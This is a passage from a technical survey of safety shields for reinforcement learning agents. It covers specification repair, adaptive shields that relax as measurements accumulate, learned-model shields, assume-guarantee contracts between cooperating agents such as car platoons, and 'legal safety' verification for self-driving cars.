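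The agents trained for 10 million steps, and the table shows averages over five training runs. An agent counted as successful if the oxygen never ran out, even if it rescued nobody.

| Seaquest | Success in training | Success in the test | Reward in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without a shield | 19% | 0% | 0 |
| Static shield, original specification | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Static shield, repaired specification | 100% | 100% | 76 |
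| Adaptive shield | 100% | 100% | 59 |

The adaptive shield kept the agent as safe as a shield designed for the faster drain did. Its reward was lower, but the standard errors are 20 and 14 points, so the experiment does not show which of the two is better. The two methods that only penalize violations were also perfectly safe here, but they earned 20 and 22 points because their agents were very cautious.

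In training, where the drain was normal, the agent whose shield allowed for the faster drain earned 262 points (standard error 33), and the agent with the original shield earned 224 (standard error 21). The more cautious shield therefore caused no measurable loss of reward. If a more cautious shield reduces reward so little, an engineer may prefer to use it from the beginning instead of waiting for a violation.

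The repair was also easier in this experiment than it would be after an unforeseen failure. The full specification already contained a variable for the faster drain and a rule that it uses two units per step, so the repair only had to remove the statement that the faster drain never happens. Repairing an unforeseen failure would require discovering a new physical behaviour, for which the specification might not have a variable.

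### What repair cannot undo

The checker detects a violation only after it has happened, and by then it may be too late. In Seaquest, surfacing from the maximum depth of 92 takes 23 steps, which use 46 units of oxygen at the faster rate. The submarine had 48 left when the rate changed, so it could still surface from any depth. If the rate had changed at 40 units, a submarine at maximum depth would have been lost, however quickly the shield was repaired. The original shield would have allowed it to be there, since surfacing takes only 23 units at the normal rate.

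The repair also takes time. In a real mine, unlike a simulated one, the water keeps rising while the agent pauses, so the system needs a safe fallback during the repair, as a static shield does. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues note that synthesis itself is efficient, but that the exchange between learner and synthesizer can become a bottleneck if specifications are large or repairs are frequent.

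A more thorough search takes even longer. For the mine pump, which has only three signals, the algorithm of Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel generated 809 unrealizable and 3,762 realizable specifications before selecting one. They consider it too slow to use during operation and suggest that engineers predict likely failures and compute the repairs beforehand, which removes the delay only for the failures they predict.

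A faster search for a repair can give up more guarantees than necessary. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel illustrate this with a controller that shares a data bus between two devices. The specification assumes that nobody ever locks the bus. When somebody does, the method of Buckworth and colleagues deletes both this assumption and the rule that no device may use a locked bus. The controller could have kept all its guarantees under the weaker assumption that the bus is unlocked infinitely often, because it could wait for the bus to be unlocked. However, a checker cannot detect a violation of this weaker assumption, so a bus that stays locked forever would never trigger another repair.

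Researchers also disagree about how far a repair should weaken an assumption. Weaker assumptions are usually considered better because the system then works in more environments. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel instead argue for the strongest assumption that fits the observed run. A single run does not show which other violations to expect, and weakening the assumption in the wrong direction can force the system to give up guarantees at the next violation.

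The water tank example supports their argument. After a surge of 3 litres, the learner could raise the assumed maximum inflow to 3, which lowers the opening threshold from 93 to 90. If it deleted the limit instead, no shield would exist, because the tank might overflow whenever the valve opens and might run dry if the valve never opens. Raising the limit keeps the shield useful, although a surge of 4 litres would break the assumption again.

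Even the smaller change is permanent, because the method only weakens assumptions. The shield will keep blocking the valve from opening at 91 to 93 litres even if the surge never happens again or the sensor misread the level. As long as the guarantees stay the same, each repair can only make the shield more conservative. A shield can become more permissive again only if the method also learns from the times when nothing goes wrong.

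## Can a shield start cautious and relax as it learns?

A shield can strengthen its assumptions over time instead of weakening them after a violation. It starts with weak assumptions, which leave the environment player many moves, and strengthens them as it learns from measurements that some of these moves do not occur. Each stronger assumption lets it permit more actions.

### One proof for a family of models

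In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), an expert writes a model with unknown quantities and proves the shield safe for all their possible values at once. During operation, the shield only has to insert better bounds on these quantities.

One example is a train that must stop before a given point. Every second, it either accelerates or brakes at 4 m/s². The slope of the track adds an unknown acceleration f(x) at position x. The designer knows only that f never exceeds 2.5 m/s² and changes by at most k per metre. Without measurements, the shield must assume that the slope always pulls the train forward at 2.5 m/s², which leaves 1.5 m/s² of braking. From 30 m/s, the train then needs 30² / (2 · 1.5) = 300 metres to stop.

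Suppose the sensors show that f is at most 0.5 at the train's current position. Over the next 300 metres, f can rise to at most 0.5 + 300k. On an irregular track with k = 0.002, this bound is 1.1, so the train brakes at 2.9 m/s² or more and needs at most 155 metres to stop. On a very even track with k = 0.00001, it needs at most 129 metres. The train can therefore keep its speed for longer before the shield makes it brake. The measurement becomes less informative as the train moves on, so the shield raises its bound on f by k for every metre until a new measurement lowers it.

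The expert uses a proof assistant to show that the rule for accelerating is safe for every slope that fits these limits and every correct bound, so the proof still holds when the bound changes. The method also requires that a tighter bound never turn a safe state into an unsafe one. By contrast, when a shield is repaired, the water tank may already be at a level from which it can overflow. The four case studies required 32 proofs, of which 27 were automatic or needed only trivial help. Feng and colleagues estimate that an experienced user can complete each of the other five in under an hour.

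### Finding a bridge in the dark

Measurements contain errors, so a bound derived from them can be wrong. Another example from Feng and colleagues shows how their method limits this risk. A robot with a lamp has to cross a river at night over a bridge that is 2 metres wide. The centre of the bridge lies somewhere between −10 and 10 metres along the bank, and the robot can measure it from up to 5 metres away. If the centre is between a lower bound L and an upper bound U, the shield lets the robot cross at position y only if

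U − 1 ≤ y ≤ L + 1.

Such a point is on the bridge no matter where the centre lies between the bounds. At the start, the condition is 9 ≤ y ≤ −9, which no y satisfies, so the robot may not cross anywhere, but it may walk along the bank.

Each run has a safety budget of 10⁻⁷, which limits the probability that any bound is wrong. Suppose the robot allocates half of it to each bound, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.3 metres. After n measurements, the bounds are 5.33 · 0.3 / √n metres on either side of the average. The table shows the bounds for an average of 3 metres.

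| Measurements averaged | L | U | Where the robot may cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 4.60 | Nowhere |
| 4 | 2.20 | 3.80 | 2.80 to 3.20 |
| 16 | 2.60 | 3.40 | 2.40 to 3.60 |
| Exact position known | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 to 4.00 |

The agent chooses which measurements to average and how much of the budget to use, but must do so without seeing the measured values. Otherwise, it could take twenty measurements and keep only those that favour crossing. It also must not use a measurement in more than one control step. Its later position depends on earlier results, so reusing measurements would indirectly select favourable data. A robot that has used four measurements on a narrow strip therefore needs new ones to widen it. Once the budget is used up, the shield keeps its last bounds and stops relaxing.

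Feng and colleagues prove that if the real system fits the model, the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the budget. This guarantee holds from the first step, long before the bounds are tight.

### How much the relaxation gained

Feng and colleagues trained agents with no shield, with an adaptive shield, and with a fixed shield that never updated its bounds. All three agents had access to the measurement information, so the difference between the two shielded agents comes from what their shields permit. The table shows average returns over three training runs.

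| Task | No shield | Fixed shield | Adaptive shield | Crashes in training without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on varied irregular tracks, precise sensors | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Train on varied even tracks, noisy sensors | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| River crossing | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

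The shielded agents never crashed. In all but the first task, the adaptive shield recovered most or all of the return lost under the fixed one. With the fixed shield, the robot could never cross the river. Its return of −5.0 is the penalty for spending all fifty steps of an episode on the wrong side with the lamp off.

In the aircraft task, the intruder either follows the collision-avoidance rules or may behave like an opponent. Two independent tests check whether it follows the rules, and each gives a false positive with probability 10⁻⁴. Relying on one test would exceed the allowed error probability of 10⁻⁷, but both tests are wrong together with probability only 10⁻⁸. The shield therefore treats the intruder as an opponent until both tests are positive, and then permits gentler manoeuvres.

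A larger budget makes the shield relax sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the task. Raising the budget from 10⁻⁷ to 0.1 per episode increased the aircraft agent's return from 6.6 to 10.1 without a crash. The train on even tracks gained only about one point and crashed 124 times in training. Budgets also add up over episodes, so a budget of 10⁻⁷ per episode guarantees that the probability of any crash in 10,000 episodes is at most one in a thousand.

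A shield that learns can still fail if its model's fixed assumptions are wrong. In a variant of the train example, the brakes' effectiveness is unknown but assumed constant. Suppose measurements on dry rails have raised the guaranteed braking from 2 to 3.6 m/s². The shield then calculates that a train at 30 m/s can stop within 125 metres instead of 225. If rain reduces the real braking to 2.4 m/s², the train needs 188 metres. The shield keeps the 3.6 m/s² bound because it only replaces a bound with a tighter one. A designer who expects rain has to model the brakes' effectiveness as varying with time or reset the bounds.

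### Learning the model from scratch

Designers who have no family of models to start from can build a model from the agent's own runs, as Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) do in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*. Their algorithm stores all observed runs in a tree and merges two points if the same events have followed both. They use the resulting finite model to compute a safety game and a shield, and repeat the process regularly while the agent trains.

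Merging lets the shield block actions that the agent has never tried. Without it, the shield could only prevent an exact repetition of a history that ended badly. But merging too readily makes safe actions look unsafe, so Waga and colleagues merge two points only if they share a long enough sequence of events.

Early in training, most actions have no recorded outcome. A standard safety game would block them all, and the agent would learn nothing. Waga and colleagues instead let every unrecorded event lead to an extra state that counts as safe. The classical shield of Alshiekh and colleagues treats outcomes missing from its abstraction in the same way, but an engineer has ruled those outcomes out, while the unrecorded events in Waga and colleagues' method are missing only because they have not happened yet.

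The shield therefore starts permissive and becomes stricter. In the water tank, it first lets the agent open the valve at 99 litres. If the agent opens the valve at 95 litres and somebody draws water, the shield still allows the action at that level, because it checks only the environment's recorded responses. Once a recorded response leads to an overflow, the shield blocks the action, however often it went well before.

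Waga and colleagues prove that the shield guarantees safety once the learned model covers every behaviour of the real system, but it offers no guarantee before then. The proof also assumes that the system reacts deterministically once the agent's and the environment's actions are fixed, and that the shield can observe both actions.

Waga and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks, with 30 training runs each. It reduced the number of training episodes with undesired behaviour on every task. In a car-racing game, the reduction was 77% compared with training without a shield. In a grid world with a second robot, the average number of such episodes fell only from 6,996 to 5,623, and the final agent's reward dropped from 0.37 to 0.07. They attribute the lower reward to generalisation that blocked useful exploration. In a taxi task, by contrast, the share of safe test runs rose from 57% to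 100%, and the reward improved.

In *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022), Tappler, Pranger and colleagues extend the idea to environments with random outcomes. They learn an MDP from the agent's runs, merging histories whose recorded continuations do not differ significantly, and compute a probabilistic shield from it. Their first shield also permits every action. They state that a shield cannot rule out violations while the safety-relevant dynamics are unknown. On grids with slippery tiles, later shields prevented many violations as the learned model improved.

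### Estimating probabilities during operation

If the possible transitions are known, the shield has to learn only their probabilities. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger, Bloem and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to traffic lights. For each state and action, a monitor keeps a weight for every possible next state and estimates that state's probability as its weight divided by the total. After each observation, the monitor multiplies all the weights by a factor λ below 1 and adds 1 to the weight of the state that occurred. In the paper's example, 162 next states start with weight 1, and λ is 0.9. After one observation, the estimate for the observed state rises from 1/162, about 0.006, to 1.9 / (161 · 0.9 + 1.9), about 0.013.

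The factor λ reduces the weight of older observations, so the shield can adapt when the environment changes. Over many observations, the total weight approaches 1 / (1 − λ), which is 10 for λ = 0.9 and 1.4 for the value of 0.3 used in the main experiments. With λ = 0.3, the latest observation makes up 70% of the estimate. This suits traffic, where yesterday's queues matter little. It doesn't suit rare accidents, because even with λ = 0.9, an accident fifty observations ago would contribute only 0.05% to the estimate.

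The shield from Pranger and colleagues minimises the long-run average of a cost for unbalanced queues and a cost for overruling the traffic-light controller, rather than enforcing a safety rule. In a simulation of part of Helsinki, they blocked a section of the highway and put shields at six junctions. The shields adapted quickly and cut waiting times by orders of magnitude compared with the unshielded controller. At a single crossing, the shields with the highest cost for overruling the controller reacted late, because the first model counted at most three waiting cars per road.

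An earlier method that treated the traffic-light controller as an opponent took 632 seconds to compute a shield for up to nine cars per road. Pranger and colleagues modelled the controller with probabilities instead, which reduced the time to 0.16 seconds with the same performance.

Brorholt and colleagues use online estimation in a shield that blocks actions whose estimated risk exceeds 5%. They assume that the environment doesn't change, so they keep all past observations and recompute the shield every 1,000 episodes. Before the first update, nearly every action looks too risky, so the shield instead permits all actions whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest. If the worst-case risk is close to 100% for every action, this rule blocks almost nothing, so the most pessimistic model can produce a permissive shield. After one or two updates, the 5% limit applied most of the time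 in four of the five environments. In the fifth, the agent had to learn the random movements of another aircraft, which took more data.

Updating the shield more often did not reliably help. In the Gravity task, updating every 250 episodes gave a reward of −2.32 with no unsafe episodes, while updating every 2,000 episodes gave a reward of 12.92 with 8.2% unsafe episodes. In another task, more frequent updates gave the higher reward.

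### What holds before learning is finished

An absolute guarantee during learning is possible if measurement errors have a known limit. In the train task with one hill, the error never exceeds 0.3 m/s², so a reading plus 0.3 is always an upper bound on f at that place. The shield could use this bound without using up any of its allowed probability of failure. Most sensors have no such limit, so the guarantee has to include a probability of failure.

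| Shield | Knowledge needed beforehand | First shield | Guarantee during learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | A family of models that includes the real system, and the distribution of the measurement errors | Cautious | The whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − ε |
| Brorholt and colleagues | The possible transitions | Cautious model, but with a fallback | Depends on the estimator, with no limit on the risk of a run |
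| Pranger and colleagues | The possible transitions | Treats all changes as equally likely, or uses a first estimate | None for safety |
| Waga and colleagues, Tappler and colleagues | The safety specification and which observations matter for it | Permits every untried action | None |

Brorholt and colleagues compare three ways of estimating the probabilities. Only one gives ranges with a stated confidence after finitely many observations, but it needs the most data, and its shield sometimes remained too imprecise to apply the 5% limit. Their default method gives no such ranges, though its estimates also approach the true probabilities if the agent tries every transition often enough.

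The confidence stated for one update does not cover a series of updates. If each new set of ranges has a 10% chance of being wrong somewhere, the chance that at least one of nine sets is wrong could be as high as 90%. The real figure is probably much lower because the updates share most of their data. Feng and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting each new bound's failure probability from a single budget.

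In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) start from an initial safe region and recompute it from data, assuming that transition probabilities depend linearly on known features of states and actions. Their confidence guarantee covers one region fixed in advance and requires independent data. For a shield that reuses its data in repeated updates, they describe their method as a practical template unless a further argument certifies the result.

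### A shield limits its own data

A shield that learns during operation gets data only on actions the agent takes, and the agent normally takes only actions the shield permits. A shield that starts out too cautious can therefore stay too cautious. Brorholt and colleagues explain that their shield cannot distinguish an action known to be risky from one with too little data to judge.

Suppose an action is harmless, but the shield blocks every action whose risk might exceed 5%. At 95% confidence, 72 trials without an accident would bring the upper end of the action's estimated risk range below 5%. The shield allows none of these trials, so the upper end stays at 100% and the action stays blocked however long the agent runs.

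Brorholt and colleagues collect data on blocked actions by letting the agent ignore the shield in 5% of its steps and choose any action at random, regardless of what it has learned. If there are four actions, the agent tries the blocked one in 1.25% of its visits to that state, so 72 trials take about 5,760 visits. If the action really causes an accident 40% of the time, those trials cause about 29 accidents.

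In a task where the agent had to walk around a predator, a shield that used single estimates of the probabilities instead of ranges almost never let the agent leave the area around its starting point. A shield that used ranges let it reach the goal along a few narrow paths, and one that used the true probabilities let it explore more freely around its route.

A permissive start does not remove the problem entirely. If the algorithm of Waga and colleagues wrongly merges two situations, the shield may block a safe action, and the agent then never produces the run that would separate them. Waga and colleagues acknowledge that the shield interferes with its own training data, but they argue that the data eventually cover everything the shield permits. That is enough for safety in the limit, but it doesn't restore safe actions that the shield blocks by mistake.

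Another option is to collect the data in a simulator, where accidents do no harm. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues sample every action in every state, up to 20,000 times each, before the agent starts learning, so their shield has data on actions that it later forbids. But the simulator must be able to start in any state, and its probabilities must match those of the real system.

The robot at the river can measure the bridge from the bank, so it needs neither a simulator nor forbidden actions. The train can measure the slope well before its stopping point. Both shields can relax safely because their models link what the agent observes during permitted actions to the outcome of forbidden ones. For the train, this link is the limit on how fast the slope changes. The drone's model has no such link if the wind in each grid cell is independent of the wind elsewhere. To learn how often the wind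 diverts a drone flying north from 4C, somebody has to measure the wind there or fly the route.

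## Should a shield treat other agents as opponents or as partners?

Unlike wind, another vehicle can chase the agent, and a shield that treats other vehicles as opponents has to allow for this. Sometimes the agent can still escape, like the delivery drone whose shield modelled a second drone as trying to collide with it, but on a road it usually cannot. Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, point out that absolute safety is impossible for a self-driving car because another driver can crash into the back of it. If the safety game includes drivers who try to do this, the car has no winning region and no shield exists.

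Treating every other agent as hostile also rules out cooperation. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a minimal example. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is that both choose 1. The agents could be two robots at a doorway wide enough for one, where 1 means entering. A central shield that controls both robots can permit three of the four combinations. Two separate shields that each treat the other robot as an opponent permit only the one in which both wait, because if either robot enters, the other might too. If the team's reward is highest when only the first robot enters, the separate shields block the best outcome even though it is safe.

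The loss disappears if the second robot is guaranteed to stay out. Its own shield enforces the guarantee, so the first robot's shield can rely on it and let the first robot enter. Each shield still allows for everything the other agent might do within its guarantees, so this approach lies between treating the other agent as an opponent and trusting it fully. Such a guarantee has an advantage over an assumption about the wind, because engineers can build the other agent to meet it.

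### What each side has to promise

Krishnendu Chatterjee and Thomas Henzinger turned this idea into a synthesis problem called assume-guarantee synthesis, which Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues review. Given specifications φ₁ and φ₂ for two processes, the task is to build processes P₁ and P₂ that meet three conditions:

- P₁ and P₂ running together satisfy both φ₁ and φ₂.
- P₁ satisfies φ₂ → φ₁ whatever process runs in place of P₂.
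- P₂ satisfies φ₁ → φ₂ whatever process runs in place of P₁.

The two implications let an engineer replace one process without changing the other, as long as the replacement meets its own specification. The joint condition prevents the processes from satisfying the implications by making each other violate their specifications.

Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues give an example in which each process has one output that the other can read. P₁ must switch its output on infinitely often, but never in two consecutive steps. P₂ must copy P₁'s output with a delay of one step. If P₁ switches on every third step, P₂ can meet its specification by following a fixed rhythm, switching on every third step, one step after P₁. But if an engineer replaces P₁ with a version that switches on every second step, which φ₁ also allows, this P₂ fails. A P₂ that reads P₁'s output and repeats it one step later works with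 every P₁, so it solves the assume-guarantee problem.

Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues then add a rule that P₂'s output must never be off for two consecutive steps. The two processes can still satisfy all the requirements together if P₁ alternates between on and off. But φ₁ also allows P₁ to switch on only in every third step, which forces P₂ to break either the copying rule or the new one. No P₂ works with every P₁ that satisfies φ₁, so the assume-guarantee problem has no solution, even though a cooperative solution exists.

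The problem is that φ₁ does not guarantee the behavior that P₂ relies on. If φ₁ also required P₁ never to stay off for two consecutive steps, P₁ would have to alternate, and a P₂ that starts with its output on and then copies P₁ would be correct again.

Computing assumptions for a single agent shows what that agent needs, but the other agent also has to be able to provide it. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck therefore let the agents negotiate. In their example, two factory robots collect material from the same cell. The first robot can't do its job if the second parks there forever, so the algorithm computes the assumption that the second always eventually leaves the cell and adds it to the second robot's requirements. Meeting them may create new demands on the first robot, so the algorithm repeats the exchange until no new demands arise. It always terminates, and it finds a contract whenever the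 two robots can achieve their goals together.

The form of the contract matters. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck require each robot to satisfy

G ∧ (A → Φ),

where G is its promise, A is what the other robot has promised, and Φ is its own task. The robot has to keep its promise in any case, and only its task may depend on the other robot. The weaker form A → (G ∧ Φ) would release each robot from its promise as soon as the other broke its own. If both broke their promises, neither would have violated the contract.

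Some methods rely on self-interest instead of promises. One of them, *rational synthesis*, proposes a strategy to every component and assumes that the components will follow it because they would gain nothing by deviating. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues find this somewhat unsatisfactory because the system may fail if a component changes its behaviour, even if the new behaviour still meets the specification.

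### A platoon of cars

Promises can also make shields possible where none would otherwise exist. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) studies a line of cars with automatic cruise control. Car 1 is at the back, and the environment drives the front car. Each second, every car brakes at 2 m/s², keeps its speed or accelerates at 2 m/s². Speeds range from −10 to 20 m/s, so the cars can reverse. Each controlled car observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. All gaps must stay above 0 and below 200 metres. If two cars collide, both stop and their agents can no longer control them.

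A separate shield for each car would be easy to compute because it involves only three variables, but without an assumption about the car behind, no such shield exists for a car that has another car behind it. The car behind might ram it, and the rammed car would then stand still, unable to react if the car ahead reversed into it or drove away. Since the car cannot prevent the ramming, its shield would have to forbid every action in every state, even if the car could observe the gap behind it.

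Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling therefore let each car assume that the car behind won't hit it. Car 1 has nobody behind it, so its shield needs no such assumption, and it guarantees that car 1 never hits car 2. Car 2's shield relies on this guarantee and in turn guarantees that car 2 never hits car 3, and so on up to the last controlled car. The cars don't need to communicate on the road, because the guarantees are already built into their shields. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling note that human drivers reason in the same way.

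The chain must not contain a cycle. In the doorway example, suppose each robot's shield relies on the other robot staying out. Each shield then lets its robot enter, and the robots collide. Yet both shields satisfy the implication "if the other robot stays out, there is no collision", because the other robot did not stay out. The proof rule of Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling avoids this by numbering the agents and letting each one rely only on agents with lower numbers. The first agent's guarantee then holds without relying on other agents, and each later guarantee follows from earlier ones.

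The shield still treats the car ahead as an opponent. If two cars drive at 10 m/s, the rear car's shield has to allow for the front car braking until it reverses at 10 m/s. If the rear car accelerates for one second and then brakes and reverses too, the gap shrinks by 42 metres. The shield can therefore permit accelerating only if the gap exceeds 42 metres, and keeping the same speed only if it exceeds 20. If no car ever reversed, 22 and 10 metres would be enough. But the proof rule cannot use a guarantee from the car ahead, because that car already relies on the car behind. In the experiments, the environment's car chooses its accelerations at random, and the probability that it brakes ten times in a row from 10 m/s is about 1 in 187,000.

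### Scaling and learning

A central shield for the whole platoon has to cover every combination of speeds and gaps. With only three cars, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling stopped the computation after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. After they reduced the maximum gap from 200 to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes to compute, compared with 3 seconds for the separate shields. With the full 200 metres, computing one car's shield took 6.5 seconds, and the same shield works for all nine controlled cars in a platoon of ten.

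The promises also simplify learning. A car that won't be hit from behind is affected only by the cars ahead, so the agents can learn one after another, starting at the front. The goal in this experiment is to drive close together, measured by the sum of all gaps over 100 seconds. Agents trained in sequence reached a total of 26,435, or an average gap of about 29 metres. A single shielded policy that controlled all the cars did barely better than random driving, which totalled 71,871, probably because it had too many combinations to learn.

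MAPPO, a standard multi-agent learning algorithm, trained unshielded cars with a penalty for unsafe states. Its best policy had a cost of 16,854, which corresponds to an average gap of about 19 metres, but the cars drove so close together that they risked crashing. Most of its other policies were much worse, often with costs above 100,000 because of the penalties. The shielded cars kept about 10 metres more distance than the cars under MAPPO's best policy, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the extra distance is needed for safety and how much is conservatism.

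In a second experiment, a chemical plant has ten production units with storage tanks that must not overflow. Units 9 and 10 supply consumers, so they must not run dry either. Unit 9 cannot guarantee this alone, because its outside supplier may deliver less than the consumer takes. All the units therefore guarantee that they will not run dry. Units 1 to 3 can do this alone, units 4 and 5 rely on them, and so on. The shields took less than a second to compute, and the shielded agents trained in sequence again had the lowest cost, 172 compared with 291 for MAPPO.

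People still had to find these promises, which Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling call "an art".

### Certifying all promises at once

Adalat and colleagues automate part of this search, and they allow agents to rely on each other in a circle. Their algorithm starts with a global safety rule and tries many combinations of promises, one for each agent. It tests each combination as follows:

1. It checks that the promises together imply the global rule.
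2. It builds a game whose states record both the state of the environment and the status of every promise.
3. It searches for states in which it can give each agent a list of permitted actions such that every combination of listed actions keeps all the promises and leads to another such state.
4. If the starting state is one of them, the combination becomes a certified contract, and each agent's list becomes its shield.

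In the doorway example, the algorithm can certify the contract that requires the second robot to stay out. The first robot's list then contains "wait" and "enter", and the second's contains only "wait". If both lists contained "enter", the third step would detect the collision. The robots can safely rely on each other here because the algorithm has checked every combination of permitted actions before either robot moves.

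This check takes more computation because it covers the states of the whole system. The separate shields of Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling are fast to compute because each covers only what one agent observes.

| | Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling | Adalat and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Whom an agent may rely on | Agents earlier in a fixed order | All other agents |
| Where the promises come from | People write them | A search combines conditions that people have defined |
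| States that the synthesis covers | Those that one agent can observe | Those of the whole system |
| Platoon in the experiments | 10 cars, speeds from −10 to 20 m/s, gaps up to 200 m | 3 cars, speeds from 0 to 2 m/s, gaps up to 20 m |

In one of their test tasks, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third, the runner, has to pass through both doors to a goal. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. An ordinary shield keeps it away from the doors, because the holders could step off their plates at any time and trap it. In the certified contract, each holder promises not to leave its plate before the runner reaches the goal, so the runner's shield can let it through.

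For three of the six tasks, no set of separate shields can enforce the global rule if each shield must account for every possible action of the other agents. In a routing task, for example, each agent's reserved route must stay clear, but the agent cannot force other agents off it. In the other three tasks, separate shields exist, but agents with contracts earned more reward, approaching that of a shielded learner that controls all the agents centrally.

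The algorithm often certifies several contracts, and the agents learn by trial which one yields the most reward. They train under one contract for five or ten episodes, record the team's reward, and then mostly use contracts that have recently done well. They switch contracts only between episodes, because switching mid-episode might let the first robot enter the doorway while the second, which entered under the previous contract, is still inside. Every certified contract is safe, so trying a bad one only lowers the team's reward.

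Adalat and colleagues prove that if one of the certified contracts permits the best safe policy, shielding causes no lasting loss of reward. They don't prove that the search will find such a contract or that the agents will settle on it. The search certified only 22 of 12,001 combinations for the platoon and considered only two in the pressure-plate task. It can use only conditions that a person has already defined, such as "the holder has not abandoned its plate", so the method still depends partly on the designer's skill.

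### Drivers who are supposed to obey the law

Robots from one factory can carry shields that enforce their promises, but nobody can install a shield in a human driver. Traffic law offers a substitute. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, describe a safety layer that sits between a self-driving car's route planning and its steering and brakes. Like a post-shield, it works with any planner. It repeats the following cycle while the car drives:

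1. For every other road user, it computes all the places that this road user could occupy over the next few seconds without breaking the laws of physics or the traffic rules.
2. It takes the first part of the planned path and adds an emergency manoeuvre that brings the car to a safe state.
3. It checks that the combined path never overlaps with any of the places from the first step.
4. If the path passes, the car follows it. If the layer finds no path that passes, the car carries out the emergency manoeuvre from the previous cycle, which the layer has already verified.

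Koschi and Althoff list the traffic rules that the prediction uses. For instance, other vehicles do not reverse, do not enter lanes against the direction of traffic, give way to those with priority, and keep a safe distance behind the self-driving car. They also stay below the speed limit multiplied by a factor the engineer chooses.

Without such rules, the car could hardly drive. *Interaction-Aware Occupancy Prediction of Road Vehicles*, an earlier paper from this line of work, explains that predicting all possible behaviours can block unnecessarily large sections of the road. Pek, Koschi and Althoff assume in their tests that vehicles can accelerate at up to 8 m/s². If an oncoming car could do this in any direction, it could move 3.5 metres sideways into the self-driving car's lane in less than a second. The layer would then find no safe path past any oncoming car.

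The rules also limit the threat from vehicles the car cannot see. Koschi and Althoff place an imaginary vehicle wherever a real one could emerge from a hidden area, at any speed the rules allow. If the car has priority at a junction, the imaginary vehicle in the side street must wait, and the car can drive on. Without the priority rule, the car would have to slow down at every blind side street. *Don't double it* (2026), a paper on predicting hidden road users, describes earlier systems that assumed the worst case, such as an infinitely long vehicle emerging at maximum speed. It reports that this assumption can cause deadlocks in dense traffic and even create danger, because the self-driving car becomes unpredictable to others.

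*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction* (Krasowski, Wang and Althoff) uses the same predictions to shield a learning agent. The agent can change to the left lane, change to the right lane or continue straight ahead. The shield blocks every choice for which it finds no verified path. If it blocks all three, a cruise control with a safety proof takes over. The agents trained on 5.1 hours of recorded traffic from German motorways, replacing one car in each scene. Shielded agents learned faster than unshielded ones and caused no collisions during training or afterwards. A later paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets* (Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff), extends the approach to city driving, including crossing intersections.

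An agent that relies on other drivers' promises also has to keep its own. The layer ensures that the car causes no collisions, but traffic law demands more. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Mair and colleagues, 2025) trains a planner to predict its own violations of German motorway rules by rewarding it for staying well within them. In tests on recorded traffic, the planner could prevent violations beyond its planning horizon, but a reward does not guarantee compliance.

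### When a driver breaks the rules

A classical shield stops protecting its agent once the environment breaks an assumption. The self-driving car's safety layer instead drops the broken assumption only for the driver who broke it and keeps it for everyone else. For example, if a car crosses into the oncoming lane, the layer no longer assumes that this car will stay on its side. According to the web page of CommonRoad's *SPOT*, the prediction tool behind these systems, the area this driver may occupy then grows, which leaves the self-driving car less room. This resembles repairing a GR(1) specification, but it needs no new synthesis because the engineers have prepared a switch for each rule in advance.

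The switch, like a repair, can come too late. If an oncoming driver swerves into the car's lane from ten metres away, the car may have no way to avoid the crash, because the layer verified its emergency manoeuvre only against lawful behaviour.

The guarantee therefore has to be weaker than "no collisions". Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, call it *legal safety*, meaning that the car never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. If another driver breaks a rule and a collision follows, the guarantee means only that the car was not at fault.

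### Is it enough not to be at fault?

To the objection that nobody can restrict what other drivers do, Koschi and Althoff reply that their assumptions come from applicable law, and that a guarantee under these assumptions is better than none. They also argue that no collisions would occur if every road user adhered to legal safety. Traffic law then works like a contract between agents, in which each driver's duties are promises that together are supposed to imply the global rule that nobody collides. Right of way, for example, determines who waits when two drivers' paths cross.

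Some evidence suggests that the approach works in practice. In critical urban scenarios recorded in real traffic, the system of Pek, Manzinger and colleagues executed only safe paths, even when its planner did not know that other road users existed. In a 2020 press release from the Technical University of Munich (TUM), Althoff said that simulations showed no loss of driving performance. Koschi and Althoff also tested their predictions in a BMW on real roads. They report that the predictions were robust against road users who broke rules in these experiments, but this does not prove that they are robust against violations in general.

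One objection to a shield that considers only lawful behaviour is that a collision injures people whoever caused it, and human drivers often avoid accidents by allowing for other people's mistakes. Suppose a car approaches a stop sign much too fast. Until it crosses the line, it may not have broken the priority rule, so such a shield can let the self-driving car continue when a careful driver would brake.

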